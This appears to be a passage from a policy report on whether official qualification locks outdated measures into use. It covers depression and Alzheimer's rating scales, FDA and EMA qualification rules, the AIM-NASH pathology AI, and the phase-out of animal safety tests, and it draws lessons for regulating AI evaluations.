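Hengartner, Jakobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficacy of new-generation antidepressants assessed with the Montgomery-Asberg Depression Rating Scale*, tested this with data from placebo-controlled trials. They compared 109 trials that used the 17-item Hamilton scale with 28 that used the Montgomery-Åsberg scale. To put both on a common footing, they calculated an effect size for each trial:

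effect size = (improvement on drug − improvement on placebo) ÷ standard deviation of scores

The average effect size was 0.27 on the Hamilton scale and 0.30 on the Montgomery-Åsberg scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even a small difference would matter to a company if it were real. A simple trial needs roughly 15.7 ÷ (effect size)² patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect. That comes to about 215 patients per group with the Hamilton scale and 174 with the Montgomery-Åsberg scale, or about a fifth fewer.

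The comparison is limited because the two scales were used in different trials, with different patients and drugs. When Hengartner and colleagues adjusted for differences such as year and trial size, the gap grew to 0.07, which was close to statistical significance. For one drug, vilazodone, the effect was 0.09 on the Hamilton scale and 0.41 on the Montgomery-Åsberg scale. Hengartner and colleagues suspect publication bias, because all three vilazodone trials that used the Montgomery-Åsberg scale were published in journals, but only two of the six that used the Hamilton scale were.

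Hengartner and colleagues also warn that a measure which responds more to a drug isn't necessarily a better measure of depression. The Montgomery-Åsberg scale is arguably better designed and perhaps slightly more sensitive. That is a good reason to prefer it for new trials, but it doesn't show that trials using the Hamilton scale missed large benefits. The main evidence that the Hamilton scale was clearly worse concerns its items, and critics and defenders disagree about how much those matter.

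### The balance shifted without a ruling

The Hamilton scale has become less common as the primary endpoint, or main measure of results. In *Choosing the Appropriate Rating Scale for Patient Inclusion and Primary Endpoint Definition*, Zu Eulenburg, Kott and colleagues analyzed 110 company-sponsored trials that started in 2017 or later. The primary endpoint was the Montgomery-Åsberg scale in 87 and the Hamilton scale in 23, a ratio of almost four to one. In Hengartner's older collection, Hamilton trials outnumbered the others by almost the same ratio.

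The two collections are not strictly comparable because Zu Eulenburg and colleagues included only trials that used at least one of the two scales. Their figures show companies' current preference between the scales, but not what share of all depression trials uses either.

Researchers also kept using the Hamilton scale to help select patients, in 49 of the 110 trials. In 29 trials, they used it alone for selection and then measured the results on the Montgomery-Åsberg scale. Among the trials that reported whether they had met their primary endpoint, the success rate was 50% with either scale (6 of 12 trials with the Hamilton scale and 23 of 46 with the Montgomery-Åsberg scale).

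US guidance permits this freedom. The FDA's *Major Depressive Disorder* (2018) lists the Hamilton and Montgomery-Åsberg scales and a children's scale as primary endpoints the agency has accepted in late-stage trials. Other endpoints may be acceptable, but a company that wants to use a new one should ask the FDA for advice first. The document, which is meant to replace guidelines from 1977, is not binding, and the FDA still listed it as a draft in April 2026.

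Companies took nearly four decades to move from one accepted scale to another, even though no rule required them to keep using the older one. They had little reason to hurry because it was unclear whether the newer scale was better.

### A memory test for trials that had no standard

According to the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology (ACNP), researchers before 1979 had little agreement on how to assess drugs for dementia, and no instrument was used consistently enough to compare trials. To address this, researchers introduced the ADAS-Cog in 1984 as the cognitive part of the longer Alzheimer's Disease Assessment Scale. Its 11 parts cover memory, language and the ability to carry out deliberate actions. A trained rater takes 30 to 60 minutes to give it. Scores run from 0 to 70, and a higher score means worse impairment.

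The FDA began drafting guidelines for dementia drugs in 1988, after a dispute over whether the drug tacrine worked. Its outside advisers met in the early 1990s to review the draft. They concluded that a drug had to show a benefit on both the ADAS-Cog and a clinician's overall impression of the patient, according to The Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter on drug regulation. The clinician's impression was meant to show that a better test score made a difference in the patient's life.

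The advisers would consider several alternatives for the second measure, but the ADAS-Cog was fixed. Paul Leber, who ran the responsible FDA division, nevertheless wanted to avoid "premature closure" on the choice of instruments, because people were still developing new ones. He saw the whole field as at a formative stage. The FDA adopted the ADAS-Cog under those conditions, and it was still the usual choice a generation later.

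### The patients changed and the test saturated

Early ADAS-Cog trials enrolled people whose dementia was already obvious. Later trials increasingly recruited people with mild disease, or with mild cognitive impairment, which can come before dementia. These patients do well on many of the tasks. *New scoring methodology improves the sensitivity of the Alzheimer's Disease Assessment Scale-Cognitive* (Verma, Beretvas and colleagues, 2015) reports average starting scores of 22.6 to 30.1 in five Alzheimer's disease trials run by one academic network, compared with 11.0 in the same network's trial of mild cognitive impairment.

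A task has a ceiling effect when many patients already get the best possible result, so their scores can't improve and may not reflect small declines. *Putting the Alzheimer's cognitive test to the test* examined data from 675 people and found no ceiling effect in the total score. But The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reported that 8 of the test's 11 parts had significant ceiling effects, all except word recall, word recognition and orientation (knowing things like the date and place). The same researchers had found this pattern before in patients from earlier trials.

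Both results can be true because few people get full marks on every task. Three tasks that still separate patients are enough to spread out the totals, so anyone who checked only the totals would have missed that most of the testing time goes on tasks that barely separate mild patients. A treatment's effect has to show up in the few tasks that remain.

The ADAS-Cog saturated because drug companies gave it to healthier people, whereas AI benchmarks saturate because the systems being tested improve. Nobody had gamed the ADAS-Cog, and it could still be useful for the patients it was designed for. In qualification terms, companies had started using it outside its original context of use.

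Some researchers blamed the test's low sensitivity for the long run of failed Alzheimer's trials. But the drugs may simply not have worked, in which case a better test would not have made the trials succeed. As with antidepressants, weak results alone can't show whether the drug or the measure is at fault.

### Repair or replace

Verma and colleagues tried to get more information from the same answers by scoring them differently. The usual method adds up the points, as if every task measured the same ability and each point meant the same amount of decline. They used item response theory to estimate memory, language and praxis (the ability to carry out deliberate actions) separately, and accounted for how hard each item was. In simulations, trials of mild-to-moderate disease needed fewer patients and less time to detect an effect when scored this way.

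They also rescored a real trial of huperzine A, a plant-based drug, and found a clearer treatment effect than the old scoring had. This is weaker evidence, because they chose a trial that had failed overall but already showed signs of an effect. If those signs were due to chance, a more sensitive score could have made a chance result look stronger. Still, their simulations show that better measurement was possible without giving patients new tasks.

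Others combined old tests with new ones. *Cognition comes of age* describes Catch-Cog, a composite that keeps the three ADAS-Cog tasks least prone to limitations and adds tests of planning and mental control. The article says reusing familiar tests is an advantage, partly because much data already exists and trial sites and regulators know them. Researchers also made versions of the ADAS-Cog with 3 to 13 items. *Alzheimer's Disease Assessment Scale–Cognitive subscale variants in mild cognitive impairment* found that word recall, delayed word recall and word recognition contributed much of the overall score. Delayed recall, which patients lose early, was not among the original 11 parts.

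Regulators encouraged some change. In Alzforum's *Alzheimer Activism*, Russell Katz, then a senior FDA official, suggested that a company studying mild disease could replace the ADAS-Cog with a test of a single mental function. He still wanted a separate measure of everyday functioning to make sure patients benefited.

The scale that has benefited most is the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB). It rates a person from 0 to 3 in six areas, including memory, judgment, home life and personal care, and adds up the ratings. The total combines thinking with everyday functioning, which suits early disease. But this means the CDR-SB measures something broader than the ADAS-Cog does, so it is not a straightforward improvement.

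Yu and colleagues studied 314 Alzheimer's trials, which used 128 different primary endpoints, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The most common endpoint was the ADAS-Cog, used in 145 trials (46%), followed by a short screening test, used in 45. FDA guidance seemed to drive the adoption of some endpoints, including the CDR-SB. Its effect was hard to separate from that of changing science, since regulators and companies were both responding to the shift toward earlier stages of the disease.

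The old test, the ADAS-Cog, is still used in a large share of Alzheimer's trials. *Finding Treatment Effects in Alzheimer Trials* searched a public registry in February 2020 for late-stage trials and found the ADAS-Cog in 74 and the CDR-SB in 46. In 2026, *Baseline FDG-PET Brain hypometabolism as a predictive biomarker of cognitive decline* still called the ADAS-Cog the gold standard for measuring cognition in these trials.

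For mild patients, a version of the ADAS-Cog that concentrated on the informative tasks, or scored them better, should have been an improvement. There was weaker evidence for a general replacement. The Pink Sheet's *Alzheimer's Endpoint ADAS-Cog Likely Here To Stay Despite Clinical Failures* reported that experts saw no proven alternative, even though they knew that raters made mistakes with the scale.

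### What held the two scales in place

Some of the reasons for keeping an old endpoint are on record, while others are plausible guesses from how companies plan trials.

| Force | Hamilton scale | ADAS-Cog |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with old trials | Documented: it let companies compare new drugs with older ones | Documented: researchers value the large stock of past data |
| Sample-size planning | Inferred | Inferred |
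| Trained raters | Inferred: experience improves ratings, but nobody has shown that this delayed a switch | Documented in part: trial sites know the test |
| Regulatory precedent | Precedent documented, effect on companies inferred | Precedent documented, with some evidence that guidance affects choices |
| Commercial caution | Documented by expert opinion only | Inferred |

Sample-size planning gives companies a reason to keep using a familiar scale. A company has to predict how much scores will vary before it can decide how many patients to recruit, and it can estimate this from past trials that used the same scale. If the standard deviation of scores on a new scale is 20% higher than expected, the trial needs 44% more patients to have the same chance of success. Such surprises are less likely with a familiar scale, but this does not prove that companies kept either scale for that reason.

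Companies testing antidepressants would also have reason to avoid adding an unfamiliar endpoint, because the FDA estimates that about half of all trials of effective antidepressants fail. According to one expert's account of the Hamilton scale from around 2010, regulators were comfortable with any validated scale, but many companies were afraid that leaving Hamilton's out would look like a lack of confidence in the drug. This is one informed opinion, and the later move to the Montgomery-Åsberg scale shows that the fear was not permanent.

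These forces can keep a good measure in use as well as a bad one. Being able to compare results with earlier trials is useful, and a company may be right not to switch to an unproven scale.

### Neither scale needed qualification to last

The FDA is not known to have formally qualified either scale. Its depression guidance lists the Hamilton scale as an accepted endpoint but does not mention qualification. The agency has qualified another depression questionnaire, the SMDDS, and regulators have endorsed trial models built on ADAS-Cog data, but neither decision qualified the Hamilton scale or the ADAS-Cog.

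Qualification also cannot have been what first made these scales standard. Congress wrote the present qualification procedure into law in 2016, when the Hamilton scale was 56 years old and the ADAS-Cog was 32, and both had become standard long before. The Hamilton scale became standard mainly through habit, and guidance later confirmed it. The ADAS-Cog owed more to the FDA, whose advisers made it one of the two measures on which a dementia drug had to show a benefit.

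The critics therefore can't use these cases as evidence that qualification locks measures in. The cases also give little support to people who want the law to leave the choice of test open, because companies that were free to choose another depression scale took decades to do so. Weaker forms of official backing had mixed effects, since FDA expectations helped establish the ADAS-Cog and later guidance seems to have helped the CDR-SB gain ground on it. Qualification might have added to the inertia or prompted an earlier review of the scales, and finding out which would require evidence from measures that regulators did qualify.

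## Formally qualified drug tools: their use, revision and withdrawal

The best evidence on whether qualification makes measures hard to revise or replace should come from the tools the FDA has qualified, but there are few of them, and drug companies have seldom relied on them. *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?* (Yang, Bousnina and colleagues, 2025) counted 86 clinical outcome assessments that the FDA listed as having entered the program by October 10, 2024. The FDA had qualified seven and rejected one at the final stage, and the other 78 had not finished the process.

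Yang and colleagues searched the FDA's published reviews of approved drugs for the seven tools and found three, in reviews of 11 medicines. These three always served as secondary endpoints, which support a trial's main result, or as exploratory ones, which carry less weight. Only one, the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire (KCCQ), appeared on drug labels. It asks people with heart failure about their symptoms, physical limits and quality of life.

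Even these figures may overstate what qualification achieved. The KCCQ accounts for 8 of the 11 medicines, and Yang and colleagues date four of those uses to before the FDA qualified it in April 2020. The questionnaire was published in 2000, and FDA reviewers took it into account when reviewing a heart drug as early as 2003.

The other three medicines treat chronic lung disease. The maker of one asked the FDA about using a qualified symptom questionnaire as a secondary endpoint, and the FDA answered that the questionnaire was better suited to exploratory use. The labels of all three drugs instead reported results from the St. George's Respiratory Questionnaire, which the FDA had not qualified. This is the opposite of what critics of official tests worry about, which is that qualified measures will crowd out others.

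The FDA's wording helps explain this. In its letters, the FDA qualified all seven tools for exploratory use and added that they needed more development. A company that wanted to base an approval on one would still have had to supply much of the evidence itself, which qualification is supposed to make unnecessary. Such a weak endorsement can hardly entrench a tool, so these seven are a poor test of the critics' fear. The bone density measure that the FDA qualified in December 2025 has a much stronger endorsement, since companies can use it as a surrogate endpoint in the trials that decide approval.

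Yang and colleagues also note that none of the seven outcome assessments appears in the FDA's table of surrogate endpoints, which is expected because outcome assessments are not surrogates.

Three of the paper's four authors may have had an interest in its conclusions, since it came from the drug company Genentech and Howard University, and Genentech would gain from a faster program. Anyone can check the counts against public records, but the authors' explanation, which puts most of the blame on the FDA, calls for more caution. Two of them also sat on the Friends of Cancer Research working group, so that group's similar complaints are not independent confirmation. The search covered only approved drugs, so it would have missed a qualified tool used in a trial that failed or was still running.

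More recent FDA figures show that the program still receives few complete applications. Reasner, Sekar and Bent (2026), in *Update on FDA’s COA Qualification Program, ISTAND Program*, counted 67 outcome assessment projects at the end of 2025. New proposals fell from 22 in 2020 to 8 in 2025. Developers submitted only 11 complete applications from 2019 to 2025, two of them in 2025. The presentation, by FDA officials, gives no new total for qualified assessments.

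### The depression questionnaire that the FDA did qualify

In November 2017, the FDA formally qualified the Symptoms of Major Depressive Disorder Scale (SMDDS), which patients fill in themselves, for adults with major depressive disorder. The older Hamilton scale lacked this recognition. The Critical Path Institute, a nonprofit that develops shared tools for drug research, took the SMDDS through the agency's process in a little over seven years.

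Yang and colleagues found no drug approval by October 2024 that had used the questionnaire, which was qualified for exploratory use. Companies kept using the Hamilton and Montgomery-Åsberg scales, which the FDA accepted as primary endpoints and which had already supported approvals.

Timing may also have contributed. Companies choose endpoints years before a drug is approved, so some of the antidepressants approved by 2024 would have been too far along to adopt a questionnaire from late 2017. Nobody has separated this effect from habit or from the weakness of the endorsement. Still, the SMDDS shows that a tool can pass a formal review and remain little used, while older measures stay in use because of precedent and guidance.

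### How a qualified tool can change

Congress set out the procedure in 2016 in the U.S. Code's *Qualification of drug development tools*, and FDA's *Qualification Process for Drug Development Tools* (2020) explains how the agency applies it. The person or group seeking qualification, called the requestor, goes through three stages:

1. A letter of intent describes the tool, the need for it and the proposed context of use.
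2. A qualification plan sets out the existing evidence, the gaps in it and the studies that would fill them.
3. A full qualification package contains the results, and the FDA decides whether they support the context of use.

The FDA aims to review these submissions within 3, 6 and 10 months after it considers each one complete. Yang and colleagues found that reviews of outcome assessments took an average of 3.6, 8.4 and 12.5 months. The requestor's own work can take even longer. Friends of Cancer Research reports that the median time between the FDA's decision on the letter and the arrival of the plan was 32 months for biomarkers, and 47 months for biomarkers meant as surrogate endpoints.

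The original requestor can improve a qualified tool by starting with a new plan instead of a letter of intent, but only if the context of use stays the same. The FDA's examples include changing the markers in a panel and adding long-term data on a questionnaire. Anyone else who wants to change the tool has to start with a letter of intent.

If the Critical Path Institute wanted to drop two questions from the SMDDS, it could begin with a plan. A university that wanted to make the same change would have to begin with a letter, as would the institute if it wanted to extend the questionnaire to teenagers. Starting with a plan saves only three of the 19 months that the FDA allows for its reviews. The institute could also transfer its rights to the university, which would help if the institute had lost interest in maintaining the questionnaire.

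When the FDA qualifies an outsider's improved version of a tool, the old version does not automatically lose its qualification. The FDA may leave both qualified or merge them into one. Users also have some freedom to change how they measure a qualified biomarker. Qualification does not limit them to one technology, so a company can show FDA reviewers that another method performs about as well.

The FDA can also act on its own initiative. Under the statute, it "may rescind or modify" a qualification if it determines that the tool is not appropriate for its context of use, and it can base that decision on new information that casts doubt on the original basis for qualification. The requestor can ask for a meeting before the change takes effect, and the FDA must publish the change on its website. In its guidance, the FDA says it also intends to explain its reasons in writing, notify companies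 whose trials or applications depended on the tool, and discuss with them what, if anything, they need to do. It does not promise that a trial already under way could keep the old measure.

### What the US rules leave out

The statute gives a qualification no expiry date and does not require the FDA to review qualified tools on any schedule. Because the statute says "may", the agency does not have to act even when it finds a tool inappropriate. Outsiders can propose a modified version, but the section gives them no procedure for requesting a rescission. It also does not list the existence of a better tool as a reason to withdraw an older one.

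These gaps matter more for some failures than for others. Suppose Congress applied the same wording to AI evaluations and an agency qualified a chemistry benchmark. Evidence that the benchmark had never predicted real-world danger, or that it had been contaminated or gamed, would clearly call the qualification into question. Saturation would be a ground for withdrawal only if the context of use was ranking the leading models, not checking them against a danger threshold.

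The hardest case would be a benchmark that still did what the agency had found it could do, but was no longer the best available. Officials could argue that an inferior test is no longer "appropriate" once a much better one exists. The FDA's guidance gives some support to that argument, since it mentions "other regulatory and scientific considerations" besides new information. But nothing requires officials to read the law that way or to look for better tools.

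Leaving an outdated tool on the list does limited harm in drug development, because companies can use a newer measure without waiting for the older one to lose its status, provided that FDA reviewers agree. Companies also have a reason to want more sensitive measures of benefit, which make it easier to show that an effective drug works. AI developers have the opposite incentive when their models are tested for dangerous abilities, because a more sensitive test is more likely to find something that delays a release. If a government kept an old test qualified alongside a better one, some developers would probably choose the old one. The same rules that work tolerably for measures of a drug's benefit could therefore fail for AI evaluations.

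### Little sign of revision

Little has been published on whether the FDA revises its qualifications. Yang and colleagues found that by October 2024 the agency had not updated the letter for any of the seven qualified outcome assessments. The oldest letter dated from January 2014. The finding does not cover biomarkers or animal models, which the FDA also qualifies, so it does not show whether the agency has ever rescinded or modified a qualification.

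The KCCQ shows how a qualification letter can become outdated. After the FDA qualified the questionnaire as a drug tool, four more drug reviews used it, two of them as a secondary endpoint, but the letter still described it as a measure that needed more work. Meanwhile, the FDA's center for medical devices, which runs a separate qualification program, had qualified the same questionnaire as a primary or secondary endpoint for device trials.

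The KCCQ's official status in drug development was out of date because it was weaker than what reviewers were already willing to consider, which is the reverse of the usual worry about lock-in. Yang and colleagues also note that the guidance does not explain how a tool moves from exploratory use to use as a main endpoint. If that counts as a new context of use, the requestor has to go back to the letter of intent. Friends of Cancer Research describes a similar problem with biomarkers, where extending the context of use can mean repeating much of the original process.

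A letter may go unchanged for reasons other than neglect, since somebody has to pay for the studies behind a revision and few companies used these tools. Yang and colleagues do not report that the FDA knew of a serious defect in any of the seven tools and failed to act. Without such a case, we can infer little from the record about how the agency would treat a defective tool that many companies relied on.

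### Europe plans for maintenance but not for withdrawal

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, issues "qualification opinions" on new methods. EMA's *Qualification of novel methodologies (QoNM) for medicinal product development* (2026), updated in June, rejects fixed intervals for requalification because methods differ too much for one rule to suit them all. For example, a patient registry changes as new people join it, while an AI model can lose accuracy when its images come from a new machine.

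Developers instead propose a maintenance plan for each method. The plan has to cover how they will track versions, how they will keep checking the method, who is responsible, and what would require them to contact the EMA. The agency publishes the agreed plan as part of its opinion. A drug company that uses the method must also show in each application that the method performed as the opinion described, or that any changes did no harm.

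A plan can commit the developer to submit new evidence for assessment. Otherwise, the guidance says only that developers "may consider" asking for an updated opinion after a significant change. Such a request follows the same timetable and fee rules as the first one. When the EMA updates an opinion, it publishes the new version beside the old. The guidance on maintenance contains no procedure for withdrawing an opinion.

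| | FDA drug tools | EMA qualification opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | None in the statute | No fixed interval, but a method's own plan can require checks |
| Changes to the method | The requestor starts at the second stage, others at the first | The developer can request an updated opinion |
| New context of use | New letter of intent | New opinion |
| Withdrawal | The FDA may rescind if the tool is inappropriate | No procedure in the maintenance guidance |
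| Older version | May stay qualified or merge with the new one | Stays on the website beside the update |
| Check at each use | Generally none within the context of use | The drug company has to show that the method still performs as described |

A measure that the EMA has qualified as a secondary endpoint needs a new opinion before it qualifies as a primary one. The European rules are clearer on this point, which troubled Yang and colleagues.

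Europe does more to maintain qualified methods, while the US has a clearer way to end a qualification. The European check at each use could reveal that a method has drifted, but it removes some of the convenience of qualification. Neither system deals well with a rival developing a better tool. The EMA asks at the outset whether a method fills a gap or has advantages over existing ones, but its guidance does not require anyone to ask again later.

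### AIM-NASH: a qualified AI model that must not change

AIM-NASH, software from the Boston company PathAI that helps pathologists read liver biopsies, was the first AI tool to qualify with either the EMA or the FDA. The EMA's drug committee adopted its opinion in February 2025, and the FDA (2025) announced its decision on December 8. PathAI could improve the software much faster than anyone could revise a questionnaire.

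Researchers use the software in trials of drugs for MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. To see whether a drug works, a pathologist examines a small piece of liver under a microscope and scores fat and inflammation each from 0 to 3, swelling of liver cells from 0 to 2, and scarring from 0 to 4. Experts often disagree, especially about inflammation and swelling, and training has not solved the problem, according to EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025). Trials commonly use two pathologists, with a third to settle disagreements.

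AIM-NASH analyses a digital image of the biopsy. One neural network labels the features pixel by pixel, and another converts the pattern into scores on the scales pathologists use. A pathologist then accepts or rejects each score. The EMA reports that PathAI trained the system on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, who had assessed over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials.

PathAI's main validation study compared pathologists who had the software's help with pathologists working alone, using a panel's consensus as the correct answer. The assisted readings matched the panel at least about as well as the unassisted ones on fat and scarring, and better on inflammation and swelling. This is good evidence that the software makes scoring more consistent. But because the panel's consensus was itself a human judgment, the study does not show that the scores predict who will develop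 liver failure or die.

AIM-NASH's qualification matters much more than those of the seven outcome assessments. In Europe, companies can use the tool to select patients for phase 2 and phase 3 trials and to measure primary or secondary endpoints. PathAI's *A New Path Forward* describes a similar scope in the US, where the endpoints can support accelerated approval, which lets a drug reach the market on early evidence that it is likely to help.

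The European opinion covers only one version of the model, which PathAI has "locked" so that it no longer learns from new data. A major change, such as a substantial amount of new training data, might require requalification. PathAI can make minor changes, but every drug company that uses the altered software has to document them in its application. According to the opinion, the EMA had no procedure for amending a qualification, but by June 2026 the agency's guidance described how developers could request an updated opinion.

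Locking the software helps keep scores comparable within a trial. A MASH trial compares biopsies from before and after treatment, and if the software changed in between, a shift in its scores could look like an effect of the drug. But the rule also gives PathAI a reason to leave the qualified version alone, because the first qualification took so long, although the EMA says it strongly encourages improvements. The US process lasted more than five and a half years. PathAI sent the FDA its letter of intent in April 2020 and revised its plan repeatedly in 2021, according to its *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response*. The European application took about 20 months from submission to adoption, after earlier advice from the EMA in 2021.

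Requalification could be quicker because PathAI can run a new version of AIM-NASH on stored biopsy images. Researchers have already used the tool to rescore several finished trials, and the EMA judged that this made the results clearer without introducing bias. San Joaquin and colleagues saw the same advantage in retesting old AI models.

The opinion also specifies one slide scanner, the Aperio AT2. A laboratory that uses a newer scanner is outside the European context of use, even if the images are just as good. Friends of Cancer Research, whose working group included a PathAI employee, wants the FDA to let developers agree some future changes with it in advance, as medical device makers can.

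### If drug trials no longer need biopsies

A better biopsy reader is useful only while trials need biopsies, and many liver specialists would like to do without them. Removing liver tissue is invasive, and patients in trials are asked to have it done more than once. The leading alternative is elastography, which sends a vibration or wave through the liver to measure its stiffness, which tends to be greater in scarred livers.

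The FDA has accepted a letter of intent to qualify one form of elastography as a surrogate endpoint for adults with MASH who have moderate to advanced scarring but not cirrhosis, the most severe stage. The proposal is for a "reasonably likely" surrogate, which can support accelerated approval. The FDA quoted Frank Anania, who directs its liver and nutrition division, as saying that such tests "could replace liver histology", the examination of tissue under a microscope. But an accepted letter is only the first stage, and about half of the 61 biomarker projects that Friends of Cancer Research counted had never got past it.

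Specialists have moved faster than regulators. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Delphi panel backs liver stiffness measures for monitoring MASH therapy* reports that 80% of a 23-expert panel agreed that non-invasive tests should replace biopsy as the preferred way to measure treatment outcomes. The published study, *Expert Delphi Consensus on Surrogate Endpoints* (2026), is more cautious. It supports the change for monitoring patients in routine practice but treats both biopsy and non-invasive measures as key to evaluating treatments. As late as November, Loomba (2026), in *MASH Follow-Up Gaps Start With Low Recognition*, was discussing what it could take for regulators to accept non-invasive tests in place of biopsy in drug trials.

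If regulators accept elastography, AIM-NASH could stay qualified while fewer and fewer trials use it. The software would read biopsies as accurately as before, so the FDA would have no obvious reason to rescind the qualification. The old qualification would be harmless unless it kept companies using biopsies when a better measure was available.

AIM-NASH could slow the move away from biopsies by making them more attractive. If its scores are less noisy, trials can be smaller, and companies have less reason to look for an alternative. Much of that effect would come from the software's accuracy, with or without qualification. Qualification would add to it if companies stayed with biopsy mainly because regulators had already approved a way of reading it. The FDA is willing to consider elastography, however, so endorsing a biopsy reader does not seem to have led it to rule out the alternative.

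Qualification could also favor old measures because it is easier to qualify an improvement to an accepted measure than a replacement for it. PathAI could validate AIM-NASH by showing that it agreed with expert readings on an established scale. Sponsors of a new surrogate endpoint have a much harder task, because they have to connect the measure to patients' eventual outcomes. The EMA typically expects trials that record both the surrogate and the final outcome, and usually an analysis of several such studies across different treatments.

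The FDA's newest qualification program, for tools that don't fit the older categories, shows a small sign of this. Reasner and colleagues describe two AI-based outcome measures that the program recently accepted for development. Both build on established assessments and aim to measure an existing endpoint better rather than create a new one. An agency that qualified AI evaluations would face the same imbalance. A developer could validate an automated grader for an accepted benchmark by comparing it with human graders, but the designers of a better benchmark would have to show that its scores predicted real-world harm.

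## Tests written into regulations: animal safety tests and car emissions

A drug company can ignore a qualified tool but not a test that a regulation requires, so compulsory tests should show most clearly whether official status keeps outdated measures in use. US regulators required a general safety test for vaccines and similar products for more than 75 years, and European standards prescribed a test on rabbits for more than 50. The European Union (EU) judged the carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of cars by a laboratory test that became less realistic almost every year.

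### Two mice and two guinea pigs

*Removal of the innocuity test from The International Pharmacopoeia and WHO recommendations* (Lei, Schmidt and colleagues, 2020) traces the general safety test to the early 1900s, when it was a check on serum products that contained phenol-based preservatives. It later became a broad test for toxic contaminants in biological products, such as vaccines and blood products. It appeared in the first US Code of Federal Regulations in 1938, according to FDA's *Revocation of General Safety Test Regulations That Are Duplicative of Requirements* (2014).

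FDA's *General safety* (2014) sets out the procedure in its final form. The manufacturer took a sample from every filling of every lot. If the product was liquid, staff injected 0.5 milliliters into each of at least two mice and 5 milliliters into each of at least two guinea pigs. They weighed the animals, watched them for seven days and weighed them again. The product passed if every animal survived, none had lost weight and none had reacted in a way that suggested a fault. If the product failed, the manufacturer could repeat the test on the species that had failed. If it failed again but half of the animals had survived, the manufacturer could run a third test with twice as many animals.

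Testing so few animals gave little information. If a contaminant killed one animal in five and had no other visible effect, all four animals would survive about 41% of the time, and the product would pass at the first attempt. Failures were also hard to interpret, because a mouse can lose weight for many reasons. Lei and colleagues report that critics called the test poorly reproducible and nonspecific, and doubted that it had any scientific relevance.

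Manufacturers had meanwhile found better ways to keep contaminants out. Rules on good manufacturing practice, which govern how factories make drugs and check their quality, entered the US code in 1963. Manufacturers also developed tests for the known hazards of each product. The regulation required the general test in addition to these specific tests, so patients' safety did not depend on it alone. The general test's main drawbacks were the animals, time and money it used.

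### Nineteen years from exemption to repeal

The FDA made exceptions to the test long before abolishing it. In 1996 it exempted certain synthetic products and products of biotechnology, because manufacturers could by then control and analyze them much more closely. It exempted cell therapies in 1998. That year it also proposed letting any manufacturer apply for an exemption, but it withdrew the proposal after critical comments and didn't adopt the change until 2003. Applicants had to show that the test was unnecessary or impossible because of how they made the product, how doctors gave it to patients or some special feature of it. A manufacturer could also use another method if it proved that the method gave at least as much assurance and the FDA agreed in writing.

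The repeal began with a review of existing federal regulations that President Obama ordered in January 2011. In August 2014, the FDA proposed removing the test. FDA's *Revocation of General Safety Test Regulations That Are Duplicative of Requirements* (2015) finalized the repeal in July 2015, effective August 3. The agency said the regulation duplicated requirements in individual product licenses or was no longer needed. It also said that it had for a number of years avoided writing specific test methods into regulations, partly because doing so made it harder for the agency and companies to respond to new technology.

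The FDA received two letters on the proposal, one from a trade association and one from an animal welfare group, and both supported it. With no opposition, the agency could probably have acted much sooner. The repeal came 19 years after the first of these exemptions and 12 years after the agency let any manufacturer apply for one.

Even then, every manufacturer that still ran the test had it written into a license and had to keep running it until the company applied to change that license. The application was fairly simple, since the company could start selling product made under the new arrangement after 30 days unless the FDA objected. One commenter wanted the agency to charge fees for continued use of the test, but the FDA decided this was outside the scope of the rule.

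The World Health Organization (WHO) stopped recommending the test for biological products in 2018, and the European Pharmacopoeia, a collection of binding quality standards for medicines, dropped it from January 2019. According to Lei and colleagues, China, Japan and Russia still required it in 2020. A company that sells a vaccine worldwide may therefore have to keep running a test that most of its regulators have dropped.

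### The rabbit test outlasted an instruction to replace it

Pyrogens are contaminants that cause fever, and in an injected medicine they can be fatal. In the rabbit pyrogen test, staff inject a sample into the veins of at least three rabbits and track their temperatures for three hours. If any rabbit's temperature rises by 0.6°C or more, they must test more animals, as *Validation of the Monocyte Activation Test* explains.

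The European Pharmacopoeia introduced the rabbit test in 1971. In 1987 it added a test that uses an extract of horseshoe crab blood cells to detect endotoxins, the most common pyrogens, which come from certain bacteria. That test misses other pyrogens, so it could not replace the rabbit test for every product. The monocyte activation test, which the Pharmacopoeia added in 2010, uses human blood cells and can detect both endotoxins and other pyrogens.

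From then on, the rules conflicted. Under the Pharmacopoeia's chapter on the rabbit test, manufacturers were to replace it with the monocyte test wherever possible, once they had validated the new test for their product. A 2010 EU directive also required people to use a recognized method without live animals where one existed. But dozens of the Pharmacopoeia's other texts, including the standards for individual medicines, still prescribed the rabbit test. In *European Pharmacopoeia Approach to Testing for Pyrogenicity*, Charton cites a survey of companies and laboratories that still used rabbits. The survey found little incentive to use an alternative while a medicine's standard named the rabbit test, and respondents also mentioned the regulatory burden of switching. Charton works for the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM), which publishes the Pharmacopoeia.

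The survey is more direct evidence that official status prolonged a measure's use than anything in the history of the depression and Alzheimer's scales. But official status was not the only cause. *Pyrogen detection methods* suggests that companies made little use of the monocyte test at first partly because fresh human blood was hard to obtain. Ready-made kits and standardized reagents later made the test easier to use. According to EDQM's *European Pharmacopoeia strategy for phasing out the Rabbit Pyrogen Test* (2024), the number of rabbits used for the rabbit test in the EU fell by half between 2015 and 2020, from about 50,000 a year. Many companies evidently switched while the old requirement was still in force.

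The European Pharmacopoeia Commission, which decides what the standards contain, concluded that encouragement was not enough. In June 2021 it endorsed a plan to remove the rabbit test from every text. In June 2024 it adopted 57 revised texts, which took effect on July 1, 2025, as EDQM's *European Pharmacopoeia bids adieu to rabbit pyrogen test in its monographs* (2024) announced. In November 2024 the Commission decided to delete the chapter that described the test. European Pharmaceutical Review's *Endotoxin testing milestone reached with European Pharmacopoeia’s animal shift* confirms that the chapter was deleted on January 1, 2026.

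By then, the endotoxin test had been available for 39 years and the monocyte test for 16. Sixteen years is the fairer measure of the delay, because only the monocyte test could detect the full range of pyrogens.

Manufacturers now assess which pyrogens could be present and choose a suitable method, since the Commission did not replace the old test with another compulsory one. Schuett and colleagues would have AI developers do much the same under a general duty to test.

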